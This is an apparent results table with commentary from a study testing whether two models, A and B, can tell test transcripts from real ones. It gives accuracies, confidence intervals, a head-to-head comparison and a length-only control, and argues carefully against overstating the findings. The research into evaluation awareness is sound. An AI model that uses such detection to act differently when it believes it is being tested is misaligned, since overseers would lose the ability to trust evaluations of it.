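| Power | 80% for a true accuracy of about 62% |
| Number of tests | Three: each model against chance, and A against B. The risk of any false positive is at most 3% |
| Model A | 121 right (60.5%), Wilson interval 51.4% to 68.9%, exact p = 0.004; answered "test" 113 times |
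| Model B | 107 right (53.5%), Wilson interval 44.4% to 62.3%, exact p = 0.36; answered "test" 131 times |
| A against B | Only A right on 42 transcripts, only B right on 28. A leads by 7 points, Bonett-Price interval −3.8 to 17.7, exact McNemar p = 0.12 |
| Control | A program that sees only the length of each transcript gets 103 right |
| Not covered by the intervals | One prompt, English transcripts only, possible errors in the labels |
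| Conclusion | A did better than guessing. The study did not establish whether B can do the task, or whether A is better than B |

Both sentences of the conclusion are necessary. Writing "Model A is aware of being tested and model B is not" would treat B's inconclusive result as evidence that B is unaware, and would imply a difference between the models that did not appear in the direct comparison. The score also isn't enough to show that A is aware, because A may have used some feature of test transcripts other than their length.
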